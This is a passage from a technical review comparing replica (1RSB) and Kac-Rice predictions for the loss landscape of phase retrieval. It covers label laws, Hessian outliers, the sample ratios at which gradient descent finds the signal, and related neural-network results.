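Maillard and colleagues also tried the 1RSB method and report in their conclusion that it "yields less accurate results, even at a qualitative level" for the label law and for the Hessian spectrum at local minima. They announced an extended version with the analysis and possible explanations, but they have released only the version of 19 February 2026, so this summary is all that is public. It omits the size of the errors and how they chose which minima the 1RSB calculation describes.

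An earlier test gave results more favorable to the method. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, studied phase retrieval with the penalty $(y^2-y^{*2})^2$, which has no denominator. To sample the threshold states, they shuffled the true values among the data points. Shuffled data contain no signal, so gradient descent settles after a long time at a plateau, which they took as the threshold loss. Shuffling has almost the same effect as restricting a run to the equator, because when $\theta$ is orthogonal to $\theta^*$, the output $y_i$ depends only on components of $x_i$ that are independent of $y_i^*$.

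They calculated the theoretical values from the 1RSB formula, setting the overlaps between valleys and with the signal to zero and choosing the weight $\mu$ so that the Hessian would be marginal. They compared the predicted loss and the first four moments of the label distribution with averages over 1,000 runs in 2,048 dimensions at several sample ratios. They found that the 1RSB loss was a good approximation and that the moments agreed well. They plot the remaining discrepancy in the loss in an inset but do not state its numerical value.

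Bonnaire and colleagues measured the error in one way, by computing the sample ratio at which minima on the equator become unstable towards the signal for $a=1$. The 1RSB label law gives 6.9, about 5 per cent above the 6.55 obtained with labels from simulated pinned states. The Kac-Rice law does worse on this measure, with Maillard and colleagues obtaining 5.94 from it. The instability depends on the average of $y^{*2}\ell''/(1+\chi\ell'')$, which gives a large weight to data points with large true values and to predictions near the edge of the allowed range, where two label laws that look alike can still differ.

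The 2020 test and the 2026 statement are easier to reconcile given that two clearly different laws can have similar low moments. For a data point with $y^*=1$, $a=1$ and $\chi=1$, the 1RSB law puts no predictions between $-0.71$ and $0.71$. The Kac-Rice law, without any weight on the loss and ignoring the extra factor that marginality introduces, puts about 18 per cent of them there. The difference would be obvious on a plot of the label law, but the average of $y^2$ differs by only about 10 per cent, at 0.89 for 1RSB and 0.80 for Kac-Rice.

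### Possible reasons for the replica error

Nobody has published a test that isolates the cause, so the explanations that follow are conjectures, although some have more support than others.

The jump in the prediction map is the most likely cause of the error in the label law. For the penalty with a denominator, the 1RSB law leaves out all predictions with

$$y^2<y^{*2}-\frac{a+y^{*2}}{4\chi}$$

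whenever the right-hand side is positive. On a plot of $y$ against $y^*$, the excluded region is close to a wedge. At $a=0.01$ and $\chi=1$, a data point with $y^*=1$ cannot have a prediction smaller than 0.86 in absolute value under the 1RSB law, compared with 0.50 under the Kac-Rice law. The simulated labels follow the Kac-Rice law closely. If $\chi$ at those minima is anywhere near 1, many simulated predictions must therefore fall in the region that the 1RSB law leaves empty. The 2020 penalty has the same problem at every positive $\chi$, because without the denominator the double well becomes deeper without limit as $y^*$ grows.

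The jump would also spoil the Hessian. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues choose $\mu$ by the marginality condition, which in the notation used here is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(dy/dh-1)^2\big]=1 .$$

A jump makes this average infinite. To get a finite solution, we have to leave the jumps out and count only the slope inside each valley. The condition should place the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk at zero. But if we compute the Hessian from the resulting label law, the lower edge comes out at

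$$\lambda_-=\frac1\chi\,\mathbb E_{y^*}\big[\rho(0\,|\,y^*)\,\Delta(y^*)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the height of the jump and $\rho(0\,|\,y^*)$ is the density of the field at zero, where the jump occurs. The extra term arises because each jump lowers the average of $y\,\ell'$, which the sphere constraint subtracts from every eigenvalue. For $y^*=1$, $a=1$, $\chi=1$ and $\mu=0$, the quantity in brackets is 0.56, while a perfectly fitted data point with the same true value has a second derivative of 4. A 1RSB spectrum obtained in this way has a gap above zero, whereas the Kac-Rice spectrum that matches the simulations reaches down to zero. That would be an error "at a qualitative level", but without the unpublished figures we cannot know whether it is the one Maillard and colleagues saw.

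The same infinite average makes the 1RSB solution unstable. Sarao Mannelli et al. and Bonnaire et al. both expect that further steps of replica symmetry breaking would reduce the error.

Marginal minima may cause a separate problem, which would remain even without the jump. In the pure p-spin model, the most numerous minima are marginal and all typical marginal minima have the threshold energy, so requiring marginality is enough to find the most numerous ones. In phase retrieval, however, Maillard and colleagues find marginal minima over a band of losses. The 1RSB marginality condition selects a single loss, and there is no general reason for it to be the typical one. In the Kac-Rice calculation, we can select the most numerous minima directly by setting the multiplier $\lambda_e$ to zero.

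Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also mention finite size as a possible reason for their discrepancy. This is a weak explanation for the error reported in 2026, because the Kac-Rice formulas describe the same infinite-dimensional limit and match simulations at $d=512$. Finite size would have to distort the simulations in a way that happens to agree with the Kac-Rice formulas and not with the other theory.

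Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, compute the training and test errors that a message-passing algorithm reaches in related models, and they expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better. For models with one hidden direction, they express the attainable loss through a Parisi-type formula, which is not limited to one step of replica symmetry breaking. In their example, the data come from a ReLU function of one projection plus noise, and they fit a different function to them by maximising a correlation. Simulated gradient descent closely follows the predicted errors and overlap with the signal.

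However, we can learn little about rugged landscapes from that example. Montanari and Zhou compute the predictions in a limit of many data points and a weak signal, where the problem becomes a generalised spiked tensor model. The fitted function, $x+\sqrt2\,(x^2-1)$, has degree two, so it contributes only linear and quadratic terms. A function with only those terms has at most two local minima on a sphere, apart from special cases. One step and many steps of symmetry breaking would give the same prediction there. A comparison for phase retrieval below the trivialization point would be much more informative.

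### Why the average count works so well

The Kac-Rice predictions that match the simulations are annealed, so in principle they could describe the minima of a few exceptional datasets. Maillard and colleagues call the predictions approximations for this reason, and they consider it an open question whether annealed and quenched complexities agree in this problem.

At the equator, the annealed and quenched complexities coincide in the Gaussian landscapes studied by Ros and colleagues, because typical minima there are independent of each other. This argument does not fully apply to phase retrieval. The risk is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so zero overlap between copies always solves the quenched equations. But two orthogonal minima still share the true values $y_i^*$, and the annealed calculation can shift the distribution of $y^*$ away from a Gaussian, which makes many minima more likely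 at once.

Such a shift may gain little for the most numerous minima. If every prediction is allowed and $\lambda_e=0$, the field $h$ in the Kac-Rice law is standard Gaussian for each true value. Every true value then has the same total weight, so the distribution of $y^*$ stays exactly Gaussian. In this case the annealed law already satisfies the condition that the quenched calculation would impose on the true values.

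Phase retrieval departs from this ideal case because some fields allow two valleys for the same data point, and the Kac-Rice formula counts both. In the example with $y^*=1$, $a=1$ and $\chi=1$, about 21 per cent of fields have two valleys, so the weight of that true value rises by 21 per cent. No data point has more than two valleys, so this effect can at most double a weight. The marginality condition adds another factor that may increase or reduce the shift, so this estimate is rough. The simulations also limit how large the total shift can be, because their true values are Gaussian by construction and a strongly distorted distribution of $y^*$ would show up in the comparison of the joint label law.

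Away from the typical loss, $\lambda_e$ is nonzero, and the weight of a true value depends on how well a prediction can fit it. The annealed law then gives more weight to datasets whose true values are easy to fit for losses below the typical one, or hard to fit for losses above it. The annealed count should therefore be less reliable for the deepest minima than for the common ones. Similarly, in the Gaussian landscapes without a signal that Kent-Dobias and Kurchan studied, the annealed count of minima goes wrong only very close to the lowest energy. Because gradient descent stops near the typical loss, the simulations test the annealed count where it should be most accurate.

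The argument weakens as the overlap with the signal grows, since typical minima then also overlap with each other. Maillard and colleagues find that the average loss still agrees at overlaps of 0.1 and 0.2. At larger overlaps, their predictions of when gradient descent escapes differ from the simulations, and they suggest finite-size effects and the annealed average as likely causes. A numerical solution of the quenched formula for phase retrieval would distinguish between these causes.

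## Which method predicts when gradient descent finds the signal?

In 2019, Stefano Sarao Mannelli and others showed that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, can find the signal while exponentially many poor minima still exist. They studied the spiked matrix-tensor model, in which the data are a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor that both contain the signal. Gradient flow first approaches the threshold states, and it escapes if a BBP transition has turned them into saddles, each with a single downhill direction towards the signal.

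Sarao Mannelli and colleagues then observed the same sequence in phase retrieval, using the penalty without a denominator. In a run with 2,048 dimensions and a sample ratio of 10, the loss fell quickly and levelled off near the threshold loss. After about 1,210 steps the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the bulk, and gradient descent then found the signal.

### When a minimum opens towards the signal

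Suppose that $\theta$ sits at a minimum on the equator and we move it a short distance towards the signal. If all other coordinates stay fixed, the risk has curvature $\mathbb E_\nu[y^{*2}\ell'']-\mathbb E_\nu[y\,\ell']$ along this path, which is the quantity that the refined count requires to be non-negative. If the other coordinates shift to wherever the risk is lowest, the curvature becomes

$$c=\mathbb E_\nu\!\left[\frac{y^{*2}\,\ell''}{1+\chi\ell''}\right]-\mathbb E_\nu[y\,\ell'],$$

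where $\chi$ is again the average inverse eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by $\alpha$. When the bulk has no negative part, the Hessian has a negative outlier exactly when $c<0$. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the equations for the outlier on the equator, and Maillard and colleagues extended them to any overlap $q$ by replacing $y^{*2}$ with $(y^*-qy)^2/(1-q^2)$.

The earlier $2\times2$ matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ has curvature 1 along the first axis if the second coordinate is fixed, but $1-2^2/1=-3$ if the second coordinate can adjust. In phase retrieval, a perfectly fitted data point with $y^*=1$ and $a=1$ has $\ell''=4$. With $\chi=1$, it adds 4 to the first average when the other coordinates are fixed and only 0.8 when they adjust. A data point with $\ell''=-0.5$ adds $-0.5$ when they are fixed and $-1$ when they adjust. Adjustment lowers every contribution, so as the amount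 of data grows, minima become unstable towards the signal before the refined count excludes them.

If the bulk of the spectrum starts above zero, the outlier separates from the bulk and becomes negative only at a larger $\alpha$. At a marginal minimum the bulk starts at zero, so the outlier is negative as soon as it appears. Its eigenvector has almost no overlap with the signal at first and turns towards it as $\alpha$ grows.

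### Why the count does not register the outlier

A single eigenvalue has almost no effect on the growth rate of the count when $d$ is large. Moving one from 1 to $-0.5$ halves the average number of critical points, which lowers the growth rate by 0.0014 at $d=512$ and by 0.00007 at $d=10{,}000$.

For $a=0.01$, $q=0$ and $\alpha=6.5$, Maillard and colleagues' refined count has a complexity of about 0.007, which corresponds to around $10^{30}$ points at $d=10{,}000$. Typical points in this count are saddles rather than minima, with a downhill direction towards the signal, because the outlier eigenvalue of the Hessian that they compute from the label law is negative at every loss where the complexity is positive.

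This does not prove that no minima are left, because the outlier equation describes only the typical critical point at a given loss. An exponentially small share of the points could have an outlier that stays above zero, and since there are exponentially many critical points, there could still be many of these exceptions. An exact count of minima would have to include their probability, and nobody has done such a count for phase retrieval.

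More data does not remove the saddles with few downhill directions on the equator, because only the random part of the risk determines where they lie. For large $\alpha$ we can estimate how many remain, because the central limit theorem makes that part Gaussian. The penalty contains the second and fourth powers of $y$, and for $a=1$ the covariance of the risk at two points on the equator with overlap $Q$ works out at

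$$\frac1n\left(30.0\,Q^2+12\,Q^4\right)$$

plus a constant. This is a 2-spin landscape with a 4-spin term, and its complexity does not depend on the factor $1/n$. If $R$ is the ratio of the second to the first derivative of the covariance at $Q=1$, the critical points whose bulk has no negative part have complexity

$$\tfrac12\log R-\frac{R-1}{R+1}.$$

For the pure p-spin model, $R=p-1$ and the expression recovers the complexity of the model's minima. It is positive whenever $R$ exceeds one. Here $R$ is 1.89 and the complexity is about 0.010. For $a=0.01$ the same calculation gives 0.008, close to the 0.007 that Maillard and colleagues found at $\alpha=6.5$.

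More data changes the outlier because the width of the bulk shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ while the curvature of the expected risk in the direction of the signal stays the same. In the Gaussian approximation with $a=1$ and $\alpha=100$, the bulk of a typical near-minimum runs from 0 to about 5.7, and the outlier is near $-2.5$.

### The thresholds in phase retrieval with a = 0.01

As $\alpha$ increases, the instability reaches the minima with the highest loss first. Maillard and colleagues find the following sequence on the equator:

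| Sample ratio | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | the highest minima acquire a negative outlier |
| between 2.76 and 4.39 | the most numerous minima acquire one |
| 4.39 | the lowest minima acquire one |
| 7.49 | the refined count of minima reaches zero |

They mark the threshold for the most numerous minima on a diagram without stating its value. For large $d$, they expect gradient descent from a random start to stay trapped below this threshold and escape above it, even though the count of minima remains positive up to 7.49. Above 7.49, there should be no poor minima to trap it.

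To test this, they measured how often gradient descent ended with an absolute overlap above 0.99, after a first phase with the overlap held at zero. They defined the transition as the range of sample ratios where the success rate rises from 30 to 70 per cent. This range agrees very well with the predicted threshold for the most numerous minima. It also agrees with the value of about 4.0 that Bonnaire and colleagues had estimated for the same loss by comparing simulations of different sizes.

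Trivialization would have been a poor predictor here, because it requires almost twice as much data as gradient descent needs. The simulations are less decisive about which minima trap gradient descent. A threshold of 2.76 is clearly too low, but the threshold for the lowest minima is only about 10 per cent above 4.0. An error of that size would not be surprising at $d=512$, so the success rates alone do not show that gradient descent stops at the most numerous minima rather than at deeper ones. Better evidence is that the trapped runs stop at losses close to the typical loss.

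### The replica prediction at a = 1

The outlier equations work with any label law, so we can also use one from the replica method. *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2025), the journal version of *From Zero to Hero*, studies how the outlier changes during gradient descent. At a random starting point the label law is exactly Gaussian, which gives the threshold of 1.13 for $a=1$.

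Bonnaire and colleagues obtained the label distribution for the threshold states in two ways. In the first, they ran gradient descent with the overlap held at zero and averaged over the labels where it levelled off. They did this in 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, extrapolated to infinite dimension and found a threshold of 6.55. Hundreds of runs in 8,192 dimensions gave the same value. As a check, the procedure reproduced the exact value of 1.13 at the starting point.

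In the second, they used the 1RSB label law for marginal states, as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had done, but solved for the overlap between valleys instead of setting it to zero. This gives 6.9. They expect finer replica symmetry breaking to close the gap to 6.55 but have not done that calculation.

Maillard and colleagues computed the corresponding Kac-Rice threshold for the most numerous minima:

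| How the threshold at $a=1$ was obtained | Sample ratio |
|---|---|
| Kac-Rice label law of the most numerous minima | 5.94 |
| Labels from simulations with the overlap held at zero | 6.55 |
| 1RSB label law, assuming marginality | 6.9 |
| Success of gradient descent at $d=512$ | 4.15 to 5.20 |
| Success of gradient descent, comparing several sizes | about 5.5 |

Which method looks more accurate depends on the value it is compared with. The Kac-Rice threshold is about 8 per cent above 5.5, the value from the success rates, while the 1RSB threshold is about 25 per cent above it. But the 1RSB threshold is closer to 6.55, the value from the states that gradient descent reaches.

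Neither reference is exact. Bonnaire and colleagues could not explain why their success rates fall short of 6.55, but suggested strong finite-size effects as a cause. The states used to obtain 6.55 are also not quite minima, because the simulations held the overlap at zero. Maillard and colleagues note that the success rate at $d=512$ rises gradually for $a=1$, so their criterion for locating the transition may not suit this case.

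If 6.55 is right in the limit, at least one assumption behind the Kac-Rice value is wrong. The annealed average may distort the label law, or gradient descent may stop at minima that are somewhat deeper than the most numerous ones and become unstable later. The measured losses are very close to the typical loss, so under the second explanation a small difference in loss would have to account for the discrepancy.

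The thresholds depend strongly on the penalty:

| Penalty | Threshold states become unstable | Gradient descent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0.1$ | 4.65 | about 4.5 |
| $a=1$ | 6.55 | about 5.5 |
| no denominator | 13.8 | mostly before 7 |

The last row corresponds to very large $a$, because the denominator is then the same for every data point. Its threshold comes from the 1RSB label law, and its success rates come from ordinary random starts in up to 8,192 dimensions. For the other two rows, Bonnaire and colleagues took the success rates from runs whose overlap they first held at zero. The predicted and observed thresholds agree best for small $a$. For the penalty without a denominator, the 1RSB threshold is almost twice the observed value.

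### Why finite-size effects are so strong

Much of the discrepancy for random starts comes from the early downhill direction, which small systems can follow before it disappears. For $a=1$ and $\alpha\approx5.05$, it disappears at $t=3$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The time needed to leave the equator grows like $\log d$, so this finite-size effect vanishes only when $\log d$ is large. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the sample ratio needed for success from a random start grows in proportion to $\log d$ between 256 and 8,192 dimensions, with no sign of levelling off.

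In one of their runs, with 2,048 dimensions and $\alpha=3.1$, gradient descent found the signal even though the minima on the equator are stable at that sample ratio. The run had reached an overlap of about 0.4 by the time its loss levelled off, and the Hessian there still had a negative outlier. Starting along the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian has a similar effect and lowers the sample ratio needed for full recovery to about 2.14.

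Holding the overlap at zero removes this effect, but not every finite-size effect. Close to a BBP transition, the outlier is very near the edge of the bulk. In the earlier example of a random symmetric matrix with a semicircle from $-2$ to 2, a term of strength $s$ places the outlier only $(s-1)^2/s$ beyond the edge. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue also fluctuates by roughly $d^{-2/3}$, which is 0.016 at $d=512$. The outlier's distance from the edge is therefore smaller than the fluctuations until $s$ is about 13 per cent above the transition, or 5 per cent at $d=8{,}192$. At a marginal minimum, fluctuations of this size can determine whether a downhill direction exists, so the outcome varies between datasets and the success rate rises gradually.

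A second effect raises the observed threshold. A run leaves a saddle at a rate set by the saddle's negative eigenvalue, which is close to zero just above the transition. A simulation with a fixed number of steps can therefore count a run as a failure even though the run would eventually have escaped.

### Starting closer to the signal

When Maillard and colleagues increase the starting overlap $q_0$, the sample ratio at which gradient descent succeeds falls faster than the ratio at which the theory predicts typical minima become unstable. Gradient descent therefore finds the signal at some sample ratios where, according to this prediction, typical minima are still stable.

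Part of the mismatch comes from labelling the runs by $q_0$, since failed runs often end at a larger overlap than $q_0$. Maillard and colleagues therefore replotted the success boundary against the average final overlap of the failed runs, which moved it closer to the prediction but left a clear gap.

They think the rest of the gap between the predicted and observed thresholds is likely due to finite-size effects and the annealed average. They expect a quenched calculation to lower the predicted threshold, but finite-size effects may be lowering the observed one, so the present data cannot show how much each contributes. The numerical solution of the Kac-Rice formulas also becomes unreliable as the overlap approaches one, which limits the comparison there.

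### Where does gradient descent stop?

Both methods need an assumption about which minima trap gradient descent. Maillard and colleagues assume that the most numerous ones do. They call this a plausible working hypothesis and note that it would be correct if the size of a minimum's basin of attraction did not depend on its loss. Testing the hypothesis directly would require measuring the basins, which they consider a highly challenging open problem.

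The 1RSB calculation assumes that gradient descent stops at marginal states, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues took from studies of spin-glass dynamics. In phase retrieval, that assumption allows a band of losses, and for $a=0.01$ the instability thresholds across the band range from 2.76 to 4.39. Even if the label law were exact for some marginal minima, the prediction would remain uncertain if gradient descent reached different minima.

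### Following the trajectory in neural networks

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) avoids this assumption by computing the Hessian along the path of gradient descent. It studies two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons, where only the first layer is trained. The true values depend on a few hidden directions in the data. Gradient descent begins to learn the easy directions within a constant number of steps. The remaining directions, which the paper calls hard, include the signal in phase retrieval, because $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ give the same true values.

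Their calculation uses dynamical mean-field theory, a set of equations that describes gradient descent exactly for any fixed number of steps as $n$ and $d$ go to infinity. They prove that the weights remain almost orthogonal to the hard directions during that time, and that above a certain sample ratio the Hessian develops negative outliers whose eigenvectors point partly towards the hard directions. Taking the number of steps to infinity after $d$ gives the predicted threshold for learning.

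The test case was a single neuron trained on noiseless phase retrieval, using GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. The predicted threshold is a sample ratio of about 6.0, which matches the success rates from random starts in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. It is close to the Kac-Rice threshold of 5.94 only by coincidence, because the model and the loss are different. Starting from the best known spectral estimate of the signal reduces the required sample ratio by a factor of about five. The best algorithms can obtain some information about the signal at a sample ratio of 0.5, one twelfth of the threshold for the randomly initialised neuron.

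The same mechanism explains a form of grokking, in which a model first fits its training data and only much later performs well on new data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and a sample ratio of 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later, the neuron aligned with the signal and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as the sample ratio approaches the threshold from above, because the negative eigenvalue that drives the escape goes to zero there.

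The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, but the escape takes a number of steps that grows like $\log d$. The link between the two is a hypothesis that simulations support. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, find a related effect in simple networks with more parameters than they need. The Hessian at initialisation has an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the signal, and this produces an effective threshold for learning that shifts slowly with the dimension, as in phase retrieval.
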